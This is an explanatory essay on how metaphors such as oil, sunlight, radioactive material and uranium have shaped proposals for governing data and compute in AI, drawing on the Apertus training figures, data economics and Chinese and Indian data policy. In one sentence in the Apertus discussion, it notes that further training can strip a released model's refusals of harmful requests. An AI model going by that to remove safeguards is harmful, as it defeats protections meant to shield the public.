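# How resource metaphors for data and compute have shaped AI governance proposals

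## Data, compute and how a comparison can steer policy

Modern AI models need very large amounts of data and compute. Data is the text, images and other records that a model learns from. Compute is the computing power used to train the model and later run it, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Lawmakers have little experience of governing either, so people who propose rules for AI often compare them to resources with a longer legal history, such as oil, common land, electricity or uranium. These comparisons suggest policies, such as making companies pay royalties for data because it is like oil, or having governments control who gets compute because it is like uranium. Whether such policies follow depends on how data and compute behave, which the making of a single model shows fairly well.

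### From text and chips to a working model

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and they published much more about how they did it than AI companies usually do. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a text collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages, all from the web. The team removed pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, along with toxic material and personal information.

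During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model guesses the next token, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more likely. After 15 trillion tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, some arithmetic and much that nobody has catalogued.

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. The number looks like something out of astronomy, but a short division makes sense of it:

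6.74 × 10²⁴ ÷ (70 × 10⁹ weights × 15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 6.4

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Doubling the text therefore doubles the compute, and doubling both the text and the number of weights quadruples it. Data and compute are separate inputs, but a developer can't use more text without the chips to process it.

The chips were GPUs, graphics processors that are good at doing huge numbers of simple sums at once. The run used up to 4,096 of them, and at full scale each processed 723 tokens a second. It consumed about 6 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), not counting failures and downtime. The team estimates that repeating the run would take about 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the chips alone were not enough, because the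 engineers also had to clear storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network linking the chips.

Training produces a file of seventy billion numbers, called weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The Apertus team trained the model further on example conversations so that it would follow instructions, and put the weights online.

Using a finished model is called inference. A computer runs a user's question through the weights and produces an answer token by token. Inference doesn't adjust the weights, so each token takes about a third as many operations as in training, but it continues for as long as the model is used. By May 2026 Google was handling 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). That monthly total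 is more than two hundred times the size of the Apertus training collection.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add a third technical input, algorithms, meaning the methods and code that determine what the chips do with the data. In explaining what each input does, they describe data as the "raw material" and compute as an "engine" that runs on it, which shows how readily even specialists who are trying to be literal use resource metaphors.

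### What kind of goods these are

Five properties decide most of the questions about how a resource comparison fits.

A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich but not a radio broadcast. It is *excludable* if its owner can, at reasonable cost, stop others from using it, which is possible for a cinema but not a lighthouse. It is *depletable* if use permanently shrinks the stock, as burning coal does. A park bench is rival but not depletable, because two people can't sit in the same spot but sitting on it doesn't use it up. A good is *storable* if it can be kept for later use, like rice but unlike a night in a hotel room. It is *copyable* if people can duplicate it for almost nothing, like a recipe.

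| | Rival | Excludable | Depletable | Storable | Copyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No | Until someone releases it | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | No, but they fail and age | Yes, at a loss of value | No |
| An hour of chip time | Yes | Yes | Gone, used or not | No | No |
| Model weights | No | Until someone releases or steals them | No | Yes | Yes |

The least controversial entry is that data is nonrival. Melbourne Business School's *Like oil, data must be refined before it's valuable* reports a talk in which Google economist Hal Varian named this as one of the biggest differences between data and oil. The AI industry relies on this property. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the model's developers took about 70% of its 12.5 trillion training tokens from collections published by the chipmaker Nvidia, which still has all of that text. Training does not use text up either.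 Models train on a lot of text (*K2-Horizon* (2026) lists four that each trained on about 21.9 trillion tokens), and a developer can run out of text that its models have not yet trained on, but it can still use the old text to train the next model.

Whether data is excludable is a harder question, and good sources seem to disagree. The Economist's *Are data more like oil or sunlight?*, from 2020, calls data excludable because encryption can control who gets access. Sastry and colleagues consider data inherently difficult to control. Both are right, at different moments. A hospital can restrict access to its records, but the restrictions do very little once a copy is out. The Apertus team ran into this problem with websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, because older crawls already contained their pages. The team chose to remove those pages, but the site owners could not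 have recalled the copies themselves.

Data also isn't fungible, so one batch can't replace another of the same size. *Big Data Is Not Big Oil* (Scholz, 2020) contrasts 100 terabytes on Medicare patients in Tampa with 100 terabytes on rain and sunshine at a farm outside Des Moines. Chip time is much closer to a commodity with a going rate. *EngGPT2* (2026), the paper on another open model, reports about 250,000 GPU-hours and multiplies by €2 to get a cost of €500,000. The unit is rough, because a newer chip does more work in an hour than an old one, but buyers can still compare offers.

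Chips are unusual among the ingredients of AI because they are physical objects. A seller can refuse to ship them, and nobody can duplicate one at home. Sastry and colleagues point out that a handful of firms dominate the key steps of design, lithography (printing the circuits) and manufacture. Chips aren't used up the way oil is, but they do fail. The engineers training Apertus on thousands of chips expected a failure every few hours, so they saved the state of the model every 250 steps and kept spare machines ready to limit the computing time lost in a crash. Time when chips sit idle is also lost, because people can stockpile chips but not the hours they would have worked.

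Unused GPU-hours can't be saved for later, but training in a sense stores compute in a file of model weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, built the next version of the larger model by training the old weights on 2 trillion further tokens, without repeating the first 15 trillion. Anyone who downloads those weights benefits from millions of GPU-hours without having owned a chip. The download page asks users to agree to an acceptable use policy, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that further training can remove a released model's refusals of harmful requests. Although the weights are nonrival, users are still limited by inference, because every running copy needs chips, which are rival.

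### How a comparison brings a policy with it

A comparison has a source, which is familiar, and a target, which somebody wants to understand. The speaker points to a feature the two share. The listener then assumes, often without noticing, that the target has other features of the source and that the same rule suits both.

Different metaphors for data imply different owners and policies. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas sets out four. As oil, data is a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it. As sunlight, it is a public resource that society ought to pool and share, with less emphasis on individual privacy. As a public utility, it calls for public investment and new institutions to look after it. As labour, it belongs to the people whose activity produced it. *Data as oil, infrastructure or asset?* (2019) also examines which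 meanings each metaphor makes clear and which it hides, particularly about ownership.

Maas identifies five stages at which metaphors have an effect, beginning well before any law is written. The first is invention. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" seems to have helped keep engineers and investment in the field. At the second stage, research on a technology's effects, a metaphor can attract a particular discipline, as when the likeness between software code and legal text drew in lawyers. The third stage is setting the political agenda. Vivid accounts of the injuries caused by blinding lasers and landmines helped campaigns to ban them, although similar appeals did less against "killer robots". At the fourth stage, when officials start work on a policy, a metaphor can narrow the tools they consider. If they call AI a product, product-safety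 law looks like the obvious law to apply, even though it may miss risks that arise during development, before anything is on sale.

The fifth stage is legislation and the courts, where judges routinely reason by analogy. In copyright suits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs described the models as collage tools that hold compressed copies of their pictures. Others replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, a comparison that would suggest fair use or no copyright issue at all.

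These are illustrations, and several rest on other scholars' arguments rather than on measurements. Maas is careful about this, and cites an experiment in which describing crime as a virus instead of a beast reduced the majority for law-and-order policies but did not eliminate it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and argues that borrowed analogies structured the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI variously as a product, infrastructure and an intermediary. That may be so, but the EU already had a large body of product-safety law, and its officials might well have used it whatever anyone had compared AI to.

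Comparisons to a product, infrastructure, an intermediary or a weapon all describe AI as a whole. Maas's list of 55 analogies for AI also includes AI as a critical strategic asset, with nuclear weapons as the example. Comparing compute with uranium makes a narrower claim, about one ingredient of AI. The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because both use the word "nuclear". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found both. Some works focus on how AI might affect the balance of power. One result is a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from a dash for superintelligence by being able to attack each other's AI facilities. Other works focus on chips, which are physical objects with few suppliers, and examine whether governments could control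 them as they control fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.

A person can accept one of these comparisons and reject the other, for example by thinking advanced AI is as dangerous as the bomb while doubting that anyone can keep track of chips. A common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses all over the economy. This is a reason not to call it a weapon, but it doesn't settle whether chips are scarce and traceable enough to control, though it does raise the economic cost of controlling them. Resource comparisons are claims about inputs, so they should be checked against the properties of those inputs.

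### Three questions to put to a comparison

Maas doubts that a metaphor can be wrong at all; it can only suit a given purpose better or worse. Scholz is stricter, and asks whether two things have "similar enough properties in themselves" to justify similar regulation. There is a way to keep both. As a figure of speech a comparison may be as loose as its author likes. As an argument for a policy it has premises, and three questions bring them out:

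1. Which features do the source and the target supposedly share?
2. Which of those features does the policy depend on?
3. Does the target have them?

The second question matters most. Data differs from oil in many ways that don't matter, and a long list of differences can discredit the comparison without weakening the case for the policy. Similarly, a striking likeness may have no bearing on the rule that somebody wants to derive from it. Sometimes the policy depends on a feature that nobody mentioned.

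Hatz would add that a comparison can fail the three questions and still be worth making. Writers on AI can draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary for deterrence, warnings about schemes that collapsed, and a precedent for discussing drastic measures seriously, even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology. That seems right. The three questions apply when someone argues that a rule for one thing should be applied to another because the two are alike.

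At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, Ruth Porat, then finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that data was more like sunlight than oil. Kinney, in *Is big data more like oil or sunshine?*, quotes her reasons: data is "actually unlimited", and several applications can use it at once. Business Insider noted that the French authorities had fined Google $57 million the day before over its data collection. The BBC, which faced no such fine, made the same comparison in *Data is not the new oil*, based only on supply.

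Comparing data to sunlight supports a policy of open data, under which governments, universities and perhaps companies should publish what they hold so that as many people as possible can use it. The Economist makes the point that nobody blocks sunlight in order to charge for it.

Open data policy relies on data being nonrival, which it is. An accurate map of a city would be worth publishing even if nobody ever drew another, because a thousand people can use it at once without getting in each other's way. The policy therefore doesn't depend on unlimited supply, the feature people mention most when they compare data to sunlight. But it does depend on two other features of sunlight that proponents of the comparison tend to leave out. Nobody has to pay to produce sunlight, and it reveals nobody's secrets.

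Unlike sunlight, data is often expensive to produce and often contains secrets. The Economist reported that one start-up, Scale AI, had 30,000 people labelling footage from self-driving cars. It also reported that firms hold data back partly because it can reveal too much about their products. The Economist's *Rethinking how we value data* lists breaches of personal information among the spillovers of data, alongside benefits for health care. The comparison with sunlight is therefore a strong argument for publishing weather records that taxpayers have already paid for. It is a weaker argument for publishing a carmaker's labelled video, because somebody has to pay for the next batch, and it gives no reason to publish a patient's medical file.

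## Data as oil: ownership and payment for personal data

Porat compared data to sunlight in response to a much better-known slogan, that data is the new oil. People often use that slogan to argue that individuals own the data about them and that companies should pay for it, though the man who coined it was making a different point.

### How the phrase changed

Clive Humby, a British mathematician, used "Data is the new oil" as the title of a talk to American advertisers in 2006, according to *Data as a commodity* by the ICO, Britain's data regulator. He meant that raw data, like crude oil, is worth little until somebody refines it. The economist Farronato (2025), in *Data as the New Oil*, thinks the comparison fits well on this point, because oil had a slow start too. Edwin Drake drilled his first well in Titusville, Pennsylvania, in 1859, and it soon closed. Crude had few uses besides lamps,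 and its price was too low to cover costs. Oil became highly profitable after decades of work on refining it into petrol and plastics. On this reading, the comparison attributes most of the value to refining, which makes it an odd basis for proposals to pay people for their raw data.

In 2009 Meglena Kuneva, the European commissioner for consumers, told a meeting on online tracking that personal data was the new oil of the internet and the currency of the digital world. The digital-rights group EDRi reports in *Behavioural targeting at the European Consumer Summit* that she accepted that people were in effect paying for free websites with their data, but complained that the websites were ignoring ordinary consumer protection rules. Williams wrote in The Register that Kuneva threatened the companies with regulation if they delayed.

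The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) quotes Kuneva's line at the front, this time to support a market in personal data. The Forum called personal data a new asset class and imagined people keeping theirs in something like a bank account, deciding who could use it and receiving better compensation when somebody did.

Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy, wanted public authorities to give their data away. Kroes (2011), in *Data is the new gold*, compared data first to oil, or "black gold", and then to gold itself. Three months later she was using the oil comparison. Intellectual Property Watch's *EU Digital Commissioner* (2012) reports her proposal that anyone should be able to reuse public data automatically, without complicated permissions. She thought this could stimulate a market worth €70 billion a year at little public expense.

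In 2017 The Economist compared the big technology companies to the oil companies of a century earlier, whose power had prompted antitrust regulators to step in. In its reply, the BBC mentioned that the journalist John Thornhill had cited Alaska, which pays its residents out of oil money, to argue that data companies should fund a basic income.

In about a decade, people had used the comparison of data to oil to argue for investment in analytics, consumer protection, a market in personal data, free public data and antitrust action. They disagreed partly because they meant different kinds of data. Kroes was talking about public records, and Kuneva about people's browsing. They also disagreed because each speaker relied on only one of several facts about oil: it needs refining, it trades on a market, it fuels other industries and it once made Standard Oil a monopoly.

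### The case for paying people

The argument for payment has three premises:

1. Personal data is a valuable raw material.
2. The people it describes are its source.
3. Whoever extracts a valuable raw material should pay its source.

Therefore companies that collect personal data should pay the people it describes.

An oil company pays royalties to the owner of the oil, usually the landowner in the United States and the state in most other countries. These payments depend on first settling who owns the oil. The argument that people should be paid for their data therefore needs a further premise, that people own the data about them, which the comparison with oil doesn't establish.

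In a speech in February 2019, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed a "data dividend" through which consumers would share in the wealth that companies create from their data (Fortune, 2019). He justified it by asserting that "your data has value and it belongs to you", as quoted in Fox Business' *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California*. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, noted that he gave no hint of whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else. StateScoop's *On 'data dividend' concept, California's Gov. Newsom searches for workable strategy* called the details "fuzzy". The choice matters because a tax would treat data like oil under public land, owned by the state, while a refund would treat it like oil under land that each user owns.

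Another version of the argument treats data as labour. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, attribute it to Eric Posner, Glen Weyl and others, who say that technology companies depend on data from their users and may underpay for it because of their market power. This version doesn't require users to own their data. Bakers are paid for their work without owning the bread, and someone whose clicks improve a search engine might deserve pay for the same reason.

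Text used to train AI models already has an owner under copyright law. Farronato describes the lawsuits in which The New York Times and Getty Images, among many others, argue that AI companies needed permission to train on their work. She compares them with an earlier dispute over news aggregators such as Google News. Australia and Canada made aggregators compensate publishers through "link taxes", in 2021 and 2023 respectively, whereas the European Union's 2019 copyright directive left links and short snippets free. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by authors, the judge ruled that the training itself was fair use, meaning that it needed no permission. The AI company Anthropic later agreed, in 2025, to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading copies from pirate libraries, not for training on the books.

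Money from link taxes and copyright settlements goes to publishers and authors. A person described in a newspaper story gets nothing from either, even though the story contains data about them. Paying for training data and paying for personal data are therefore separate policies, although the oil comparison makes them sound like one.

### What one writer's text is worth

Data is valuable in bulk. Jones and Tonetti offer "a casual guess" that it accounts for no more than 5% of the economy, with 10% as an upper bound. Individual pieces of data are harder to price. Farronato cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they know what it is. Some data also stays useful longer than other data. A date of birth is useful for a lifetime, but searches for a used bicycle lose their value when the searcher buys one.

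AI training adds a problem of its own. Suppose a writer's work makes up 1 million of the 10 trillion tokens in a model's training data (a million tokens is roughly eight novels), and the model earns $10 billion. The writer's average share is

$10 billion × (1 million ÷ 10 trillion) = $1,000

This royalty-like approach credits all the money to the text and none to the chips, electricity or engineers. It also pays the same for eight good novels as for the same amount of spam.

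The alternative is to estimate the text's marginal value, which is what the company would lose without it. Jones and Tonetti looked at studies of image recognition and assumed that the error rate falls in proportion to M^−β, where M is the number of images. Their five estimates of β average 0.082, which means that doubling the number of images cuts errors by 5 to 6%. If language models behaved the same way, removing one ten-millionth of the text would raise the error rate by about 0.082 × 0.0000001, or less than one part in a hundred million, which no test would detect. If revenue fell in the same proportion, the company would lose about $82. If it could replace the writer's work with another million tokens from the web, it would lose almost nothing.

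The marginal value predicts what writers will be paid if they negotiate alone. Each can threaten only to withdraw text that the company won't miss, so the price will be close to zero. The average share is an argument for collective licences or a levy, because ten million such writers acting together could withdraw all 10 trillion tokens, and then there would be no model. They could plausibly demand some fraction of the $1,000 each. At $82 apiece they would receive $820 million in total, about 8% of the model's revenue. Anthropic's $3,000 a book is far above either figure because the authors had a stronger threat, a court judgment for piracy.

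A refinery that loses a barrel of crude loses a barrel's worth of products, so the average barrel and the last barrel are worth about the same, and a royalty can be set per barrel. There is no similarly natural rate for a royalty per token, because the average token and the last token differ in value.

Some sources, however, might be worth a lot to a company that lacks them, such as the only large archive in a small language or the only good repair manual for a common machine. But Farronato points out that sources can substitute for one another or be more useful together than apart, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them contributes. A levy could raise money for writers without solving this problem, as long as nobody claims that each payment measures the writer's contribution.

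### Who should own nonrival data

Even if nobody can price a single record, it might still matter who controls it. Jones and Tonetti built an economic model to find out. In a simplified version, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is labour, D is the data the firm can use, and η measures how much data matters. They set η at 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4%. That is a modest return, but data is nonrival. If a hundred equal firms let one another use all their records, each would have a hundred times as much data, and 100^0.06 is about 1.32, nearly a third more output from the same workers. A hundred firms that pooled their oil would have exactly as much oil as before.

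In the model, firms that own data use all of it themselves but sell little, because selling it makes a rival more likely to replace them. Society loses little when one carmaker replaces another, but the first carmaker's shareholders lose a great deal. Consumers have no reason to protect the carmaker. In Jones and Tonetti's example, Tesla owners could sell their driving records to both Tesla and its competitor Waymo, holding some back for privacy.

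The results compare four arrangements, including an ideal one in which a planner weighs everybody's consumption and privacy:

| Who decides | Share of data that other firms can use | Welfare relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers, as owners | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms, as owners | 13% | 92.5% |
| A law against selling data | 0% | 39.6% |

Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate for the American economy. Still, over a wide range of assumptions about privacy and competition, consumer ownership usually does better than ownership by firms, and where it does worse the difference is tiny.

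The gain comes from more firms using the same data, which makes everyone's cars safer, rather than from the royalties a data dividend would pay. Consumers in the model don't get rich from their data. Tesla would charge more for its cars once it lost exclusive access to the records, and the fees consumers earn from selling data might only make up the difference. An oil lease would be the wrong contract to copy because it gives one company the exclusive right to a field.

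The model also assumes that consumers can't promise their data to a single firm. In practice a carmaker might well write that promise into the terms of sale, and then ownership would do much less to spread the data. The Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The definitions do matter, because every firm in the model benefits equally from every other firm's data, which is more realistic for hospitals reading the same kind of scan than for a hospital and a bakery.

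### Data about other people

People are only partly the source of their data. The World Economic Forum divides personal data into data that people volunteer, such as a profile; data that companies observe, such as a phone's location; and data that companies infer, such as a credit score. A borrower supplies the payment history behind a credit score, but the lender or agency produces the score. Farronato says that platforms and users often create behavioural data together. A record of someone's clicks exists only because a website kept one, unlike oil, which is in the ground before a company extracts it.

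Data about one person reveals facts about others. Someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing company discloses part of the genetic code of siblings and cousins who never agreed to it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that such disclosures can make a market in personal data fail even when nobody cheats.

In the simplest example that Acemoglu and colleagues give, a platform deals with two users who are almost perfectly alike. Information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at ½, so the platform buys her data. That data also reveals nearly everything about the second user, who then has little privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for almost nothing. But the second user's data also reveals the first user, so the first user can't demand ½ either. The platform gets both users' data for a price of about zero.

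Now suppose the second user values her privacy at 3. The platform gains about 2 from the two sets of data, while the users lose about 3½ between them, so the trade leaves the three of them worse off overall. The price is still about zero. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind giving it away.

Jones and Tonetti mention an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed were willing to share the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. They cite it as a sign that people will share data for a small reward. It is an equally good example of the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because the students were sharing their friends' addresses and the friends received nothing.

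Jones and Tonetti expect companies that own data to share too little of it, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues expect people to sell too much. Much of the difference comes from the kind of data they have in mind. The value of driving records or medical scans lies in patterns across thousands of cases, and a company can learn to recognise a tumour regardless of whose it is. The value of browsing histories often lies in predicting what a particular person will do. Consumer ownership looks promising for the first kind of data but much weaker for the second, because other people's data can still reveal information about someone who refuses to sell her own.

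Unequal bargaining power further weakens the case for personal data ownership. An essay in the online magazine Bot Populi argues that once privacy is property, people can sell it, and those who most need the money will sell first. It also argues that paying for data as labour would favour the rich, because advertisers pay more to reach them. The essay does not measure either effect, but the bargaining problem is real, because one person who turns down a few dollars is no threat to a company with billions of users.

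### Monopoly and pollution

Defenders of the oil comparison can accept it without supporting royalties for personal data. *Data Isn't the New Oil; That Might Be a Good Thing*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists what the comparison gets right, including fortunes like Rockefeller's, market shares like Standard Oil's, and harm to people outside the transaction. Its main objection is that modern life depends on oil far more than on data, which is true but irrelevant to whether Google should be regulated.

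The BBC doubted the comparison with oil companies because technology firms come and go so quickly, and called their owners "more media moguls than oil barons". Nine years later, the two companies it named, Google and Facebook, are still enormous. Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect such companies to last. Data becomes more useful when combined, so all the firms in their model have an incentive to merge into one, and a company's stock of data may keep newcomers out.

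The comparison is right about concentration, but it may suggest the wrong remedy. The American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. A refinery can process as much crude under a new owner as under the old one, but splitting a hospital network in two would leave each half with fewer scans to learn from. Where privacy allows, requiring companies to give rivals access to data may work better than a break-up, because it could promote competition without that loss. Jones and Tonetti report a related point by Hal Varian, that access to data may matter more than ownership of it.

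Pollution is the other part of the comparison with oil that holds up. Bracy's *Changing the Conversation* includes an objection to the slogan from the data artist Jer Thorp, who wanted people who celebrate data as oil to remember the damage oil does. Farronato likewise compares pollution to the loss of privacy and to deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people), because the harm often falls on people who don't share in the profits.

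But the comparison to pollution is an argument against the data dividend. Governments respond to pollution with taxes and limits, and paying landowners a larger royalty doesn't reduce it. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data. They find that a tax on each sale, based on how much that person's data reveals about others, could in theory correct the market, though nobody could administer it. A uniform tax on all sales would sometimes help. They also propose that an intermediary process people's data before the platform receives it, to remove as much as possible of what it reveals about other people.

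### Data as radioactive material

Some critics would rather replace oil with something that people are afraid to store. Herr (2025), in *Protecting Society from Radioactive Data*, compares personal data to radioactive material, an idea he credits to Cory Doctorow in 2008 and Maciej Ceglowski in 2015. (This comparison concerns the danger of keeping data. It is separate from the comparison of AI chips to uranium, which concerns who can obtain them.)

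Herr objects to the oil metaphor because it encourages hoarding. A company that thinks of data as oil will collect as much as it can in case it proves useful. If data is like radioactive material, a large store of it is dangerous even when nobody intends to misuse it, and the owner has to keep working to contain it. His examples include the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the financial details of 147 million Americans, many of whom had never chosen to deal with the company.

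Herr's policy proposals have little to do with payment. He wants regulators to enforce existing rules that companies may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. He also wants companies to delete data when they have finished with it and to ask for consent again before using it for something new. He argues that consent can't justify building a huge collection, because one person is consenting to a risk that falls on many. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar result mathematically.

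The comparison with radioactive material works only if the danger of data grows with concentration and lasts. Herr claims that the risk grows exponentially with the size of the collection, but the Equifax breach doesn't show that. It was terrible because it affected 147 million people, and a breach half the size might have been about half as bad. His better example is Clearview AI, which gathered billions of photographs of faces from the web into a searchable database. The photographs posed little risk while they were scattered across the internet, but collecting them made it possible to identify strangers.

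The danger does last, at least for some data. Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace within days, a genome can't be replaced. Herr mentions a breach at the genetic testing firm 23andMe that exposed data on almost half of its 14 million customers, and the firm's later bankruptcy raised fears that it would sell customer data.

Strict limits on data would prevent some beneficial uses. In Jones and Tonetti's model, banning all sales of data reduces welfare by about 60%, mostly because each firm can then learn only from its own customers. Herr's proposals are much milder than a ban, and the model doesn't include breaches, so it can't be used to determine how strict the limits should be. It does suggest that the limits should depend on the kind of data. Herr confines his argument to data that people generate, and he accepts that testing new drugs requires health records from tens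 or hundreds of thousands of patients. Requiring hospitals to delete every scan after treatment would protect patients from leaks but deprive later patients of better diagnoses.

Comparing personal data to radioactive material understates the danger in one respect. Radioactive material decays, and a crew with a Geiger counter can find and remove a spill, but nobody can recall every copy of a leaked file. A company can be sure that records will never leak only if it doesn't collect them.

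## Data as a national reserve

States own oil more often than individuals do, and some comparisons between data and oil likewise treat data as a national resource. On this view, a population's data is a stock like an oil field, and the country with the largest stock will build the strongest AI.

### The Saudi Arabia of data

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google, made the idea of data as a national reserve famous. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports a speech in which he said that if data were petroleum, China would be Saudi Arabia. Explaining the comparison to CBS News, he said that China's 1.4 billion people ordered ten times as much takeaway food as Americans did, made fifty times as many mobile payments and rented three hundred times as many shared bicycles.

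American defence analysts took the idea of data as a national reserve seriously. According to RAND's *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020), the conventional wisdom was that data had overtaken elite researchers and faster computers as the key to using AI well. Chinese experts expected their country's population and lax privacy controls to give it a lasting lead.

The argument is that China will have the best AI because more data makes better AI and China's people generate the most data. This reasoning more or less works for oil, because refineries can turn most kinds of crude into petrol. For data, it depends on the usually unstated premise that a bicycle rental record helps train whatever system the country wants to build.

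*Messier than Oil* (2020), a study by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, examined that premise for military AI. CSET concluded that comparing countries by their total raw data is an oversimplification. A country gains an advantage by being the first to have data for a particular application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training, and the advantage is limited to that application. Commercial data transfers poorly to military uses. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the study, gives the example that data from civilian traffic would not help a self-driving tank cross a battlefield full of shell holes. CSET also thought that newer methods might reduce the need for large real-world datasets, though it was unsure how well they would suit the military.

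CSET offered these as initial insights. They are a good reason to distrust the national totals, but they don't establish which country was ahead. Later military writing supports the main point. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) call the lack of large amounts of high-quality data a fundamental limitation in warfighting, and argue that better data can make up for a smaller quantity. One of their examples is a Ukrainian drone that keeps flying when Russian jamming cuts its radio link, because an image model has locked on to the target's pixels, a task for which data on a billion takeaway orders would be no help.

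### How the prediction fared

After Lee's speech, the focus of AI moved to language models, which learn mostly from text. China, the supposed Saudi Arabia of data, is short of data for training them. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, according to The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). China's big platforms hold enormous records of daily life, but WeChat and Douyin don't share theirs with outside developers.

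Chinese companies have nevertheless built very good models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that they have narrowed the gap with the top Western models despite a severe shortage of chips. One likely reason is that a laboratory in Hangzhou can download the English-language web as easily as one in San Francisco can. A national reserve of text has little value if other countries can quickly copy it.

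Many analysts now regard compute, rather than data, as the deciding input. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. But America leads in both chips and English-language web text, so its lead in AI doesn't show which mattered more. Chinese laboratories have also come close to matching American ones with a fifth of the computing power, so chips can't be the whole explanation.

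Lee ranked countries by how much data had been recorded about their populations. That ranking has failed for language models, but it may have been sounder for the AI of 2018, which recommended videos and scored borrowers, because those products rely on data about their customers' behaviour.

### China's data market

Chinese policy describes data in terms drawn more from economics than from comparisons with oil. In 2020, officials designated data a factor of production, alongside land, labour and capital, according to USCC's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026). A government that thinks of data this way will worry about data lying idle, as it would about unused land, and will try to put it to use.

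In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy known as the Twenty Data Measures. It avoids the question of who owns data and, as China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026) explains, separates the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to sell products made from it. A hospital might hold its scans and let a software company process them, and the company could then sell a diagnostic tool. China had already used the phrase "separation of three rights" for a farmland reform under which a village owns the land, a household holds a long contract for it, and the household can let somebody else farm it. The arrangement suits data even better than land, because many people can use the same data at once.

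China's government is still building its data market. In July 2026 the National Data Administration published a trial guide for registering rights in data, as MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) reports. Registration may have only a modest effect. The draft guide created no new enforceable right, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026), though a certificate might help a company count data as an asset or borrow against it.

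Government-led exchanges are the part of the policy most like an oil market, but figures from Shanghai suggest that they play a minor part. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's data product IP registrations surpass 1,000* (2026) puts the value of the city's registered data products at about 19.6 billion yuan. Of this, 11.4 billion came from service fees, 4.8 billion from licences, and only 3.4 billion, about a sixth, from sales through trading institutions. Data isn't fungible, and buyers mostly seem to want something fitted to their own purpose.

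In October 2026 China also gained a state-owned company, China National Data Group, that looks much like a national oil company. Its founders include the State Council, three telephone companies and two electricity grid operators, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Its task is to develop and use data resources and support AI. Unlike a national oil company, which can drill wherever the state gives it a field, the data group has to connect records already held by ministries, local governments and companies, often in separate systems, and these holders may be reluctant to share them.

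### India's community data

India's proposals came closer to treating data as the property of a people. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, the country's richest man, called data the new oil and argued that Indians, not global corporations, should own and control Indian data. A draft government e-commerce policy published the next month, "India's Data for India's Development", described the country's data as a national asset that the government holds in trust.

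In 2020 an Indian government committee under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, applied the idea of data as a national reserve to non-personal data, such as anonymised records and measurements of traffic or weather. It proposed that communities should have rights in data about them. For example, a trustee acting for Bengaluru's residents could request a ride-hailing company's data on the city's traffic for a public purpose. The committee's first report also proposed requiring companies to share some data with competitors, but a revised version that December dropped this requirement.

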